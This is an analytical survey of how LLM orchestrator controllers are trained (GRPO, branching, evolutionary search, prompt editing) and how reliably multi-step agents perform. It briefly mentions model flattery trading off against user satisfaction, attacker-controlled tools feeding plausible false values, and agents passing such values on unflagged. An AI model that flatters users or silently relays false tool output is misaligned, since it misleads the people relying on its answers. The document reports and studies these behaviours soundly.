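A reward for a whole attempt doesn't show which decisions were good. If a controller makes a pointless web search, later asks the right model to write a program, and succeeds, the search gets the same credit as the program. If an attempt fails because of a mistake in the last of eight calls, the seven good calls before it are penalized too. Chen and colleagues point out that GRPO gives every token in a plan the same advantage.

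Repetition solves part of this credit assignment problem. If pointless searches are equally common in good and bad attempts, their rewards and penalties roughly cancel out. But this can take many attempts, and each one involves paid calls to other models. Two projects from 2026 try to get more information from each attempt.

Chen and colleagues have the controller write its plan in a structured format. Each entry gives one LLM agent's role, specific duty, capacity level (how powerful a model it gets), and which other agents' outputs it reads. During training, the software changes one thing in a finished plan by removing a connection between two agents, replacing a specific duty with a generic one, or moving an agent to the next lower capacity level. It then runs the edited plan and compares its reward with the original plan's.

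Suppose a plan assigns a powerful model to a step that adds two numbers. If the plan is edited to use a smaller model, the answer is still correct and the cost is lower, so the edited plan gets a higher reward. Training then makes the controller more likely to choose the lower capacity level at that point in the plan. This extra update applies only to the words that differ between the two plans, while ordinary GRPO continues to train the plan as a whole. The method ignores very small differences in reward and limits the influence of very large ones.

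Adding the comparisons to GRPO raised accuracy by about one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. On MMLU, that meant roughly 19 more correct answers out of 1,531. The trained controller's teams also used 10% to 32% fewer tokens, which is a more impressive improvement. The comparisons require extra runs during training, although the software reuses results from agents that the edit didn't affect.

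All three edits make a plan simpler or cheaper. They can show that a part was unnecessary, but not that a different part would have been better, so the controller has to find new approaches through ordinary trial and error. Testing one part at a time can also mislead. If two agents check the same calculation, removing either one does no harm, so both look unnecessary. An error would become visible only after training had discouraged the controller from using either agent.

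**Branching from a shared history.** Liu and colleagues train their controller, E³-Orch, by having it redo some of its decisions. The software first records several complete attempts. It then randomly picks a milestone (an intermediate goal) or a plan for reaching one, keeps everything that came before it, and has the controller make that decision again and continue to the end. Repeating this produces a tree of attempts. When two branches share a history, a difference between their results can't come from anything before the split.

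It can still come from luck after the split, because later decisions and the other models' answers vary from run to run. Liu and colleagues therefore look at all the attempts that pass through a decision. If k of n attempts succeeded, they calculate how probable it is that the decision is better than one with no successes in n attempts. (Both estimates start from the assumption that all success rates are equally likely.)

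The formula gives a decision with no successes a reward of 0.50. One success in one attempt gives 0.83, and two successes in four attempts give 0.92. A plain success rate would rank the first of these higher, at 100% against 50%. The formula measures how strong the evidence is that a decision can work at all, not how often it works. It still seems to help. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with the plain average, performance dropped by 1.7 to 3.3 points, depending on the type of task.

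A second reward compares the cost of everything after the decision with the cost of other branches from the same point. A third reflects whether the plan was complete and could run. Liu and colleagues convert each of the three rewards to a common scale before adding them. When they added the raw rewards first, performance fell by 1.3 to 2.0 points. They suggest this is because different combinations of rewards are hard to tell apart from the total alone.

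Branching made the largest difference. Replacing branching with ordinary independent attempts lowered performance by 3.5 to 4.2 points and made the controller use more tokens. E³-Orch probably didn't have more practice than its competitors, because the trained systems in the comparison used groups of the same size.

Training also changed which models the controller called. It could choose between a weak, cheap model and a strong, expensive one, and it knew both only from anonymous profiles. During training, the cheap model's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on a set of mathematics problems but fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The controller had therefore not just learned a general preference for cheap or strong models. Some of the untrained controllers in *ToolOrchestra*'s tests did have such a preference.

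Unlike *ToolOrchestra*, E³-Orch gives a decision that leads to a cheap failure some credit for being cheap, because its cost reward is separate from its performance reward. How much this matters depends on the weights the developer chooses. *ToolOrchestra* leaves badly formatted calls out of the update, so the controller isn't penalised for them, whereas Liu and colleagues give malformed plans a lower reward and Chen and colleagues give them a negative one.

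### Learning without gradients

A controller can also learn without gradients. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun et al., 2025) uses evolutionary search to train the small Sakana controller. On each turn, the controller picks one of seven LLMs and assigns it the role of thinker, worker or verifier. The task ends when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns.

The controller is built on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. It takes the model's internal numbers at one position in the text, rather than the text the model writes, and feeds them into a single added layer of about 10,000 weights. This layer produces ten scores, one for each LLM and one for each role. Training changes the layer's weights and some values inside the language model, fewer than 20,000 numbers in total.

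In each round, the search method, sep-CMA-ES, makes about 32 copies of the current controller, each with small random changes to these numbers. Each copy attempts tasks 16 times and receives a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The method then combines the copies into a new controller, giving more weight to the more successful ones, and adjusts how widely it varies each number in the next round.

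One round takes about 512 complete attempts. Xu and colleagues had budgets of 1,500 to 40,000 attempts, enough for roughly 3 to 78 rounds. They report that evolutionary search clearly beat reinforcement learning within these budgets. They attribute this to each weight having such a tiny effect on a yes-or-no reward that the noise in REINFORCE's estimates overwhelms the useful signal.

This result applies to a very small controller, a tight budget and REINFORCE, the same basic method as RLTF. It doesn't show that evolution would beat GRPO for a controller that writes whole plans. Chen and colleagues list the much larger Conductor among the systems trained with reinforcement learning.

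*TRINITY*'s design also makes it harder to tell why its controller made a choice, because the controller produces only ten scores. Orchestrator-8B writes out its reasoning before each call, so a person can read it, though it may not reflect the real cause of the choice.

*AOrchestra* takes almost the opposite approach by editing prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed the edits based on the records, results and costs of past attempts. The experiment ran for five rounds of six attempts each, far fewer attempts than the thousands in *TRINITY*. After each round, the prompt with the best balance of performance and cost was the starting point for the next.

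A written record of an attempt contains much more information than a single score. Claude can read in the record that the controller paid for an expensive model to open a simple file, and write an instruction against doing that. REINFORCE would need many attempts to find the same pattern. On GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research tasks, the edited prompt raised accuracy from 72.1% to 75.2% and cut the average cost from $0.70 to $0.57 per task. The higher accuracy means five more of the 165 tasks were solved, so the gain could be partly chance.

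An advantage of prompt edits is that a person can read them, reject one and keep the rest. But Claude's explanation of why an attempt failed is a guess, and a wrong guess can become a permanent instruction if the next six attempts happen to go well.

### Learning from live use

The methods above learn from tasks that developers have prepared, but a product can also learn from its users while they use it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the router considered the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

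OpenAI said that it continuously trained the router on signals from real use, including when users switched models, how often they preferred particular responses, and measured correctness. Its *GPT-5 system card* lists the same three signals. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that OpenAI didn't disclose the router's architecture or the training methods and data. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much weight each signal had, or whether the training also took into account the cost of running the slower model.

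The router can learn from a user who switches to the reasoning model after a poor answer, but it learns nothing if the user doesn't notice the error. Users may also switch because they are in a hurry or want to compare the models. Unless OpenAI ran both models on the same request, the router also couldn't learn how the other model would have answered. GRPO avoids that problem by using several attempts at each task, which would be slow and expensive for every message in ChatGPT.

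Users can also prefer the wrong answer. In the same launch post, OpenAI wrote that making its models less flattering sometimes reduced user satisfaction. Measured correctness is the best safeguard, but it requires a known answer or a reliable judge, which many everyday requests lack.

Within a week of GPT-5's launch, Fortune (2025) reported that developers were complaining of degraded performance and that many people blamed the router. Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, but it was a set of models, some weaker and cheaper. Those complaints don't show that the training signals were at fault, since a router can also choose badly because of a bug or because its operator wants to save money.

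OpenAI's launch post presented the router as temporary, saying that the company planned to combine the fast and reasoning abilities in a single model "in the near future". Such a model would still have to decide how long to think about each request, and it could still learn that from users' reactions. But there would no longer be a separate router whose choices someone could log and compare with the results.

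## Does training on task results pay off, and how far can it go?

Controllers trained on task results usually do better than the same models without that training, and they often beat the best single model by a few points. Some also cut costs sharply. But their lead over a single model tends to shrink when that model is allowed to reason more, and training can improve results only so far while the available expert models stay the same.

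### OpenAGI's 18 test tasks

Ge and colleagues trained on 10% of their 185 tasks and tested on another 10%, or about 18 tasks. RLTF gave all three open models their best overall scores. LLaMA-2-13B rose from 0.297 after fine-tuning to 0.374 after RLTF, Vicuna-7B from 0.224 to 0.302, and Flan-T5-Large from 0.211 to 0.254. GPT-4 scored 0.528 without extra training, with only a few worked examples in its prompt.

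The overall score averages measures for text, repaired images, and images generated from a description. Vicuna-7B and Flan-T5-Large scored zero on generated images in every setting, including after RLTF. LLaMA-2-13B's score on generated images rose from 0.061 to 0.122, which accounts for about a quarter of its overall gain. That measure probably covers only a few of the test tasks, so a single plan that began to work could have produced the whole increase in that score.

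The text scores are also less impressive than they look, because prompting alone did almost as well as training. The untrained LLaMA-2-13B scored 0.099, and adding examples to its prompt raised that to 0.228. Fine-tuning brought the model to only 0.157, and RLTF then raised it to 0.240.

Ge and colleagues describe using constrained decoding with RLTF but don't mention it for fine-tuning alone, so some of the improvement may come from rules that block invalid plans rather than from anything the controller learned. The result tables also give no error ranges. The best evidence that RLTF helped is that all three models improved, but 18 tasks are too few to measure by how much.

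### ToolOrchestra's 8-billion-parameter controller

*ToolOrchestra*, by researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, allows a cleaner comparison. Its controller, Orchestrator-8B, is a trained version of Qwen3-8B, and the researchers also tested Qwen3-8B without that training, using the same tools and expert models. They tested both on the text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, on FRAMES (questions that each need several Wikipedia articles) and on τ²-Bench (customer-service conversations in which the agent has to use tools).

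| Controller | What it can call | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic tools | 4.7% | 26.5% | 40.7% | 1.3 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic tools and other LLMs | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents |
| Orchestrator-8B | Basic tools and other LLMs | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents |
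| GPT-5 | Basic tools and other LLMs | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 cents |

The costs are averages over Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES. On Humanity's Last Exam, access to stronger models raised Qwen3-8B's score by 26 points, and training added another 6.5, so most of the controller's success on that test comes from the models it calls. But training cut the cost by two-thirds. Untrained Qwen3-8B called GPT-5 an average of six times per task, while the trained version, Orchestrator-8B, called it 1.6 times.

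Orchestrator-8B scored two points higher than GPT-5 with basic tools on Humanity's Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. Without error ranges, it is hard to tell whether the two-point lead is more than luck, but the cost difference is much too large to be luck. On τ²-Bench, Orchestrator-8B scored 80.2%, which is below the 84.2% OpenAI reported for GPT-5 but above the 77.7% the researchers got when they tried to reproduce that result in their own setup.

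GPT-5 did much worse when it could also delegate to other models, so an operator who already pays for a strong model may do better by giving it just a search engine and a code interpreter.

**New models.** *ToolOrchestra* also claims that its controller "generalizes robustly to unseen tools". When the controller was given expert models that weren't used in its training, its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell to 22.0% and its cost rose to 34.8 cents per task. The new set was weaker, since it included Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o but not GPT-5. Every other controller's score fell too. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the controller, for example, the score dropped from 34.6% to 17.8%.

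The weaker set probably explains most of the drop. Orchestrator-8B still had the highest score on all three benchmarks and the lowest cost, so its skill at delegating seems to carry over to new models. But the word "robustly" could mislead an operator who expects similar results after a swap. GPT-5 with basic tools would have been cheaper and far more accurate on Humanity's Last Exam than Orchestrator-8B with the new set. A change in prices alone did little harm, as the controller scored 36.9% under a price list it hadn't seen in training.

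Single models have since scored well above these results. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) lists 49.8% on Humanity's Last Exam for Claude Opus 4.8 without tools, though that figure includes questions with images, so the comparison isn't exact. GPT-5 without tools scored 23.4% in *ToolOrchestra*'s tests, so the gain from using a newer single model is far larger than the gain from training a controller.

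### The Conductor, TRINITY and the value of thinking longer

Researchers mainly at Sakana AI built and tested the Conductor and TRINITY with the same seven options. In one set of tests, each model could write at most 4,096 tokens per call and did as little internal reasoning as its settings allowed. In the other, the models could use their full budgets. The table uses results from Nielsen and colleagues to compare the Conductor with the best single model under each condition.

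| Benchmark | Best single model, limited budget | Conductor, limited budget | Best single model, full budget | Conductor, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 competition maths problems) | 46.7% | 66.7% | 90.8% | 93.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 graduate science questions) | 75.3% | 81.3% | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 57.5% | 64.3% | 82.9% | 83.9% |
| BigCodeBench (148 hard programming tasks) | 35.8% | 37.8% | 37.5% | 37.9% |

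The Conductor outscores the best model on all four benchmarks, but its lead is smaller on each under the full budget. On AIME, the lead falls from 20 points to 2.5, partly because the best model already scores 90.8% with the full budget, which leaves little room for improvement. However, the Conductor also removed a smaller share of the best model's errors under the full budget, 27% instead of 38% on AIME and 6% instead of 16% on LiveCodeBench.

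A likely reason is that a model with room to reason already plans its work and checks its answer, which is much of what the Conductor arranges from outside. It may also matter that Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor under the limited budget. Their full-budget comparison was also harder for the Conductor, because it used the best score they could find for each model, including scores from public leaderboards.

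Coordination can help more when the available models are weak. After extra training on varying sets of models, a Conductor restricted to open models beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% under the limited budget. This could matter to organisations that can't send data to an outside provider.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with TRINITY. With the output limit removed, it solved 86.2% of the LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5 alone. It needed several turns to do this, and when limited to two turns it solved 82.3%, slightly fewer than GPT-5.

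To find out how much the choice of model matters, Xu and colleagues also sent every turn to GPT-5 while keeping TRINITY's three roles. Under the limited budget, this version averaged 66.0% on four benchmarks, and the full system averaged 70.4%. So choosing between models added about four points over using the best single model in all three roles. The Conductor averaged 72.4% on the same benchmarks, but its controller is more than ten times as large as TRINITY's.

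TRINITY's controller scored 92% on MMLU when trained with evolutionary search, but 50% when trained with REINFORCE. With REINFORCE, its choice of models stayed almost uniform. Training on task results can therefore use up the budget and teach the controller very little.

On MMLU, the Conductor scored 93.1% at 0.9 cents per question. Nielsen and colleagues compare this with asking GPT-5 five times and taking the most common answer, which scored 91.3% and cost 1.4 cents. But most users ask only once. A single GPT-5 answer scored 89.8% and would cost about 0.3 cents by the same figures, so the Conductor costs about three times as much for three more correct answers per hundred.

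Across a mix of four benchmarks, the Conductor cost 2.4 cents per question. According to the paper's text, every rival coordination method except RouterDC costs more, but the paper's cost table lists another rival, MasRouter, at 1.3 cents. MasRouter was much less accurate, averaging 56.9%.

Training the Conductor was fairly cheap. It took two GPUs and 200 rounds of 256 plans each, or 51,200 plans in total. If each plan cost as much to run as one from the trained Conductor, the calls to other models cost roughly $1,200. For a company that handles millions of requests, the cost per request matters much more than the cost of training.

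### Fugu's benchmarks and its first users

Sakana AI compared its commercial system, Fugu, with three of the models Fugu calls: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Sakana AI ran Fugu's tests itself and took the other scores from the models' providers wherever it could. Fugu Ultra beat the best of the three on seven of eleven benchmarks, tied on one and trailed on three. Its largest lead in ordinary software work was on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks, where it scored 73.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam it scored 50.0%, nearly the same as Opus 4.8's 49.8%.

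A system that chooses poorly among models can do worse than one of those models used alone. Standard Fugu, which picks one model for each input, scored 59.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, ten points below Opus 4.8, although it could have sent every input to Opus 4.8. Some of the gap may come from the software around the models, since Sakana AI used a minimal setup and the providers may have used better ones. If so, Fugu Ultra's lead on the same benchmark is more impressive.

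The benchmarks don't include prices. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) notes that the launch announcement doesn't cover how much coordination adds to costs. It also reports mixed first impressions from outside users. The AI researcher Ethan Mollick found Fugu Ultra "incredibly slow", and his usual coding tests took 30 minutes. Several people praised its code reviews. One user had Fugu Ultra and Opus 4.8 build the same simple game. Fugu Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, and Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, but the user preferred Opus 4.8's game.

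These anecdotes are mixed and don't come from controlled tests, but they suggest that a controller's value depends heavily on the job. Combining several models' findings makes sense for code review, since each model may notice different bugs. It may help less with building a game, which has to work as a whole.

### The ceiling of a fixed pool

If the set of expert models and the scoring method are fixed, a "self-improving" controller can't keep getting better indefinitely. Training can only bring it closer to the best possible use of those models.

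Suppose a router sends each of 100 questions to one of two models. Model A answers 60 correctly, and model B answers 50, including 35 that A also answers correctly. At least one model is therefore right on 60 + 50 − 35 = 75 questions. A router that always picks A scores 60 and a perfect router scores 75, so training can add at most 15 points over always picking A. If A also answered all of B's 50 correctly, training would add nothing.

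More generally, if p(m, q) is the probability that model m answers question q correctly, the highest average score a router can reach over N questions is

J* = (1/N) Σ max p(m, q)

where the sum covers all the questions and the maximum is taken over the models. The room for improvement depends on how different the models' strengths are. This may explain why Fugu Ultra barely beat Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam but did better on programming.

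Xu and colleagues estimated such a limit by counting a question as solved if any of the seven models answered it correctly. TRINITY came close to this limit on three of four benchmarks, so more training with the same models could add little there. But the estimate can be too high because it counts lucky guesses. If seven models guessed at random on a multiple-choice test with four options, at least one would be right 87% of the time, but a router could pick a correct model only by chance.

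For a controller that combines answers, the limit can also be too low. In an example from Sakana AI, Fugu Ultra had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each attempt a question about the computer game *Heroes of Might and Magic III*. Gemini got a defence statistic wrong and GPT-5.5 misapplied a rule. A second Gemini instance then compared the attempts and combined their correct parts into a correct answer. Neither attempt would have counted as a success under Xu and colleagues' method. A good controller can thus get more from a pool of models than its members achieve separately, but training can't take it beyond the best possible use of that pool.

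### What can raise the ceiling

**New expert models.** Adding a better model is the most reliable way to raise the limit on the system's performance. The Conductor scored 87.5% on GPQA Diamond in 2025, when the best single model it could call scored 84.8%. Fugu Ultra, which builds on the Conductor, scored 95.5% in 2026, when the best model available to it scored 94.3%. The system gained 8 points while the best single model gained 9.5, so the system's lead shrank from 2.7 points to 1.2. Most of the progress probably came from the companies that trained the new models.

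Sakana AI promises to pass such gains on to customers by adding new models as they appear. Adding a model requires retraining, partly because standard Fugu produces a separate score for each model it can call. *SkillOrchestra* (2026) tries to avoid this retraining by recording each agent's abilities in a "Skill Handbook" outside the controller's weights. Developers could then update the handbook without another round of reinforcement learning.

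**Self-made tasks.** Ge and colleagues left self-made tasks to future work. The roughly 4,000 LLM-written tasks in *ToolOrchestra* only partly fit the idea, because they were written before training began and without the controller's involvement. New tasks can teach a controller to use its models for a wider range of requests, but they don't improve the expert models themselves.

**Self-made tools.** A controller can add to its tools by writing a useful program and keeping it. Sakana AI tested the program-writing step on old Japanese letters whose characters are scattered across the page. The task was to write a program that works out the characters' reading order. Software scored each version on how closely its order matched an expert's, kept the best ones and had the system modify them again. A simple starting program scored 0.116 out of 1. After many rounds, Fugu Ultra's best program reached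 0.776, compared with 0.642 for the best single model under the same procedure.

The test covered only 25 pages, and Sakana AI presents the program as a result, not as a permanent addition to Fugu's tools. Still, it shows how saving a program could extend what the system can do, since later requests could use it without repeating the search. Even this kind of improvement needed a person to supply the standard, in this case an expert who had marked the correct order.

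The second version of the Conductor can call itself, reading its own result and writing a new plan. This raised the average on three benchmarks from 61.9% to 63.0% with less than twice as many calls. It solved about three more programming tasks out of 148 and two more science questions out of 198, with no change on AIME. The extra attempts don't change the expert models or the controller's weights, so they are more like spending more effort on a problem than gaining a new ability, though a better second plan can still reach answers that the first one missed.

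### Does the improvement compound?

Improvement compounds when progress in one round makes further progress possible in the next. A simple model shows what this would take. Suppose a controller closes its whole gap to the ceiling in each round, and each point it gains raises the ceiling by k points because it can now build better tools or experts. If the first round brings 15 points, the next bring 15k, 15k² and so on. For k below 1, the total is

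15 + 15k + 15k² + … = 15 / (1 − k)

With k = 0.2, the controller gains 18.75 points in total, almost all of them in the first two rounds. With k = 0.5, it gains 30. The gain per round holds steady or grows only if k is at least 1, and only until the controller reaches the benchmark's maximum score.

In the RLTF, Orchestrator-8B, Conductor and TRINITY experiments, the expert models didn't change as the controller learned, so k was zero. A better controller doesn't produce better experts for the next round, so these systems are "self-improving" only in the sense that their controllers improve.

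Sakana AI came closer to testing the missing step with its AutoResearch test, in which an agent edited the code that trains a small language model, ran the training, and kept the changes that made the model better at predicting text. Each system ran 123 of these experiments over about 14 hours, and Sakana AI repeated the process three times per system. Fugu Ultra averaged 0.9774 bits per byte, where lower is better, and the best single model reached 0.9781.

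That difference of 0.0007 is smaller than the typical variation between Fugu Ultra's runs (0.0019). Sakana AI also credits Fugu Ultra with better consistency, but two of the three single models varied less from run to run. The experiment shows that these systems can carry out a long series of training experiments, and that one strong model does it about as well as a coordinated team. It doesn't show compounding, because the small model wasn't part of Fugu, so improving it couldn't help with the next experiment.

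In its launch post, Sakana AI says early users ran Fugu in an almost fully automated research mode and saw "meaningful progress with little to no human intervention". It gives no measure of that progress and no comparison with researchers who used a single model. A test would need both to show that a controller speeds up AI research. To show that the speedup compounds, the test would also have to put the resulting improvements back into the system and measure whether the next round went faster.

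## How reliably do these agents finish multi-step tasks?

An agent that usually gets each step right can still fail many long tasks, because every step is another chance to make a mistake. Results also vary from run to run, so one success doesn't show that the next attempt will work. Recent models usually handle a brief fault that a tool reports, but they do much worse when a tool returns a wrong answer without warning.

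### The arithmetic of chained steps

Suppose a task takes ten steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, so that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of finishing correctly is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, independently of the other steps, it has a 36% chance of finishing twenty steps correctly. To finish ten steps correctly 95% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

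Now add a checker that catches 80% of mistakes and lets the agent try a faulty step once more. A step succeeds if the first attempt is right, or if it is wrong, the checker notices, and the second attempt is right:

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

The probability that ten such steps all succeed is 0.988¹⁰, or about 89%. The checker therefore prevents more than 70% of the failures, even though it misses one mistake in five. This calculation assumes that the checker never rejects correct work and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

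*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which n agents each do one subtask and report to a central hub. Each agent makes an error with probability p, independently of the others, and the hub detects each error with probability d. If the hub also fixes everything it detects, the chance that the whole task fails is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

For ten subtasks with the same rates as above, this gives 10% with the hub and 40% without it.

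### When errors aren't independent

An agent that got a step wrong because it misunderstood the request will probably misunderstand it again. In the extreme case, where every retry repeats the mistake, the checker doesn't raise the success rate above 60%. The checker can still help if the agent stops whenever it finds an error. About 34% of runs would then end with a warning, and only 7% would deliver a wrong result without one.

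The checker may also make the same mistakes as the worker. If both are copies of the same LLM, for example, they may have learned the same false fact. If the checker catches only 30% of mistakes instead of 80%, it raises the success rate on ten steps only from 60% to 69%. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models make this problem worse. It reports that groups of large models reached near-total agreement and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. It argues that this happens because more capable models write more persuasive reasons, even for wrong answers, so other models are more likely to accept those answers.

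At the same average success rate per step, an agent can finish more tasks if its mistakes cluster in certain tasks. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with every step certain to succeed, and the other half are hard, with a 90% chance of success per step. The average step succeeds 95% of the time, and the agent finishes 67% of ten-step tasks, compared with 60% if every step had a 95% chance. But it finishes only 35% of the hard tasks, which may be the ones people most want help with.

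### Succeeding once or succeeding every time

Most benchmarks report an average success rate, which doesn't show whether an agent would solve the same task again. Researchers use two other measures for repeated attempts at a task. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. The table compares two agents that both average 80%.

| Agent | Average success | At least one success in 8 attempts | Success in all 8 attempts |
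|---|---|---|---|
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 80% | Over 99.9% | 17% |
| Always solves four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Which agent is better depends on the job. If software can test the answer, as it often can with a program, the agent with an 80% chance of success on every task is better because it can retry until the test passes. For issuing refunds, the steadier agent is safer because its operator can learn which requests it can't handle and give those to a person.

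Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency by having agents attempt each task five times. If p̂ is the share of attempts that succeed, the task's consistency score is

(2p̂ − 1)²

Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, a four-to-one split gives 0.36, and a three-to-two split gives 0.04. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, so the score means little without the success rate. Using only five attempts also makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

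The Princeton team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 research tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, leaving out 24 airline tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output. The remaining variation came from causes such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers.

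Every model had low or modest consistency, and the newest ones didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency, robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success into one score. Over 24 months of releases, that score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Some smaller models may also fail the same tasks every time, which the researchers' measure counts as consistent.

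Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning considerably affected many models' performance. This is a problem for a customer-service agent, because customers won't all phrase a cancellation request the same way.

Models have become better at estimating how confident they should be, but on GAIA their confidence still doesn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, if an agent gives 70% confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time, its confidence matches its overall accuracy perfectly but doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

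These agents each used a single model with tools. A controller that also calls expert models has another source of variation, because the experts' answers can change from run to run. How much this variation matters depends on whether a person reviews the result before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it works alone and its failures are unpredictable.

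### Seven kinds of failure

The OpenAGI task with a damaged photograph, an English question and a German answer can go wrong in at least seven ways.

| Failure | Example | Would the software normally report an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan | The controller repairs the picture in an order that makes it worse | No |
| Wrong expert | It asks an image classifier to answer the question | No |
| Wrong arguments | It calls the question-answering model without the question | Yes |
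| Invented tool | It calls a "German picture expert" that doesn't exist | Yes |
| Tool that is down | The translation model doesn't respond | Yes |
| Plausible but false output | The colouring model guesses the colour of a shirt | No |
| Information lost in a handover | The final answer leaves out that the colour was a guess | No |

When Ge and colleagues applied repairs in a bad order, or to images from a new source, the repairs still ran normally, so a controller could detect the problem only by inspecting the results.

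**Wrong tools and invalid calls.** *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with a large and unreliable set of tools. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. One tool, for example, takes the names of a product and a shop and returns whether the product is in stock. The agent can't see the whole list, so it has to search for tools and use each result to work out what it needs next. Each task needs at least five tool calls, and the agent has up to 100 turns. These are the results for seven of the ten models when all the necessary tools worked.

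| Model | Tasks solved | Invalid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 77.1% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | 8.3% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 52.2% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 3.1% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 6.1% |

An invalid call might use a tool the agent hasn't found, give it the wrong arguments, or rely on information the agent doesn't have yet. The published rate combines these errors, so it doesn't show how often models invented a tool. Constrained decoding, which OpenAGI used, can prevent invented tool names altogether, but it can't supply missing information.

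An agent that makes few invalid calls can still fail. Qwen3-8B made fewer than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but solved none of the tasks. *ToolOrchestra* trained its controller from Qwen3-8B, but Liu, Lin and colleagues didn't test the trained version, so their results don't show how much that training helps on these tasks.

Stronger models more often failed by choosing the wrong tool after a good start. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures, it made some progress, then made an unhelpful tool call and never progressed again. Across the models in the failure analysis, the search results already included a tool that would have helped before 78% of these unhelpful calls. The agents tended to pick tools from their latest searches, even when an older result was more useful. Better tool search would therefore solve only part of the problem.

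Invalid output can also stop a team of agents before it starts work. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system in which an LLM first recruits agents by listing them in a fixed format. With a 14-billion-parameter model, format errors caused 53% of AgentVerse's failures on a harder version of MMLU and 57% on a set of mathematics problems. The researchers picked this case because its results were unusually poor, and the model is now old. However, GPT-5.4-Mini's results suggest that small models still have similar trouble.

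**Broken tools and false outputs.** In another part of *PlanBench-XL*, the software replaced some of the necessary tools with faulty ones. Suppose the agent needs a tool that looks up the status of a refund. The replacement could do one of three things:

- return an error message, such as "endpoint unavailable";
- return a false value without warning, such as "tuna" as the refund's status;
- look up something related but different, such as the status of the order.

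Every task still had at least one working solution, but GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 52% to about 30% when only one was left, and to 11% when that solution was the longest one.

When the team tested the three kinds of fault separately, false values led to the lowest accuracy for all four models. In a test that mixed the faults, agents passed a false value on to a later tool in 42% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 56%. They never passed on an error message, though they sometimes searched for the next tool as if the failed call had worked. Related but different tools caused little trouble, because the agents could usually tell from the descriptions that these tools were unsuitable.

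A person would probably notice that "tuna" isn't a refund status. A false but believable status, such as "paid", would be harder to catch, whether it came from an outdated database or an attacker who controlled the tool.

Rabanser and colleagues found that most models kept nearly all of their accuracy when the software injected faults with a probability of 20%. The faults included timeouts and malformed replies, which an agent can often overcome by retrying. The replaced tools in *PlanBench-XL* stayed faulty, so the agent had to find another route. The two results are therefore compatible, and an operator shouldn't treat success against brief faults as evidence that an agent can replan around a tool that is gone.

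Giving agents more time didn't help much either. Whenever an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, the software prompted it to keep exploring, up to five times. Most models improved by less than five percentage points. The test favored the agents because it relied on knowing that an answer was wrong, which a real operator often wouldn't know.

How an agent fails also matters. On the tasks they failed, GPT-5.4 usually reported that it couldn't find the answer, Gemini-3.5-Flash usually kept searching without reaching one, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B usually gave a wrong value. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved more tasks than GPT-5.4, but it also gave wrong values in about a fifth of all tasks, so GPT-5.4 might be the better choice of the two for a company that can't check the answers.

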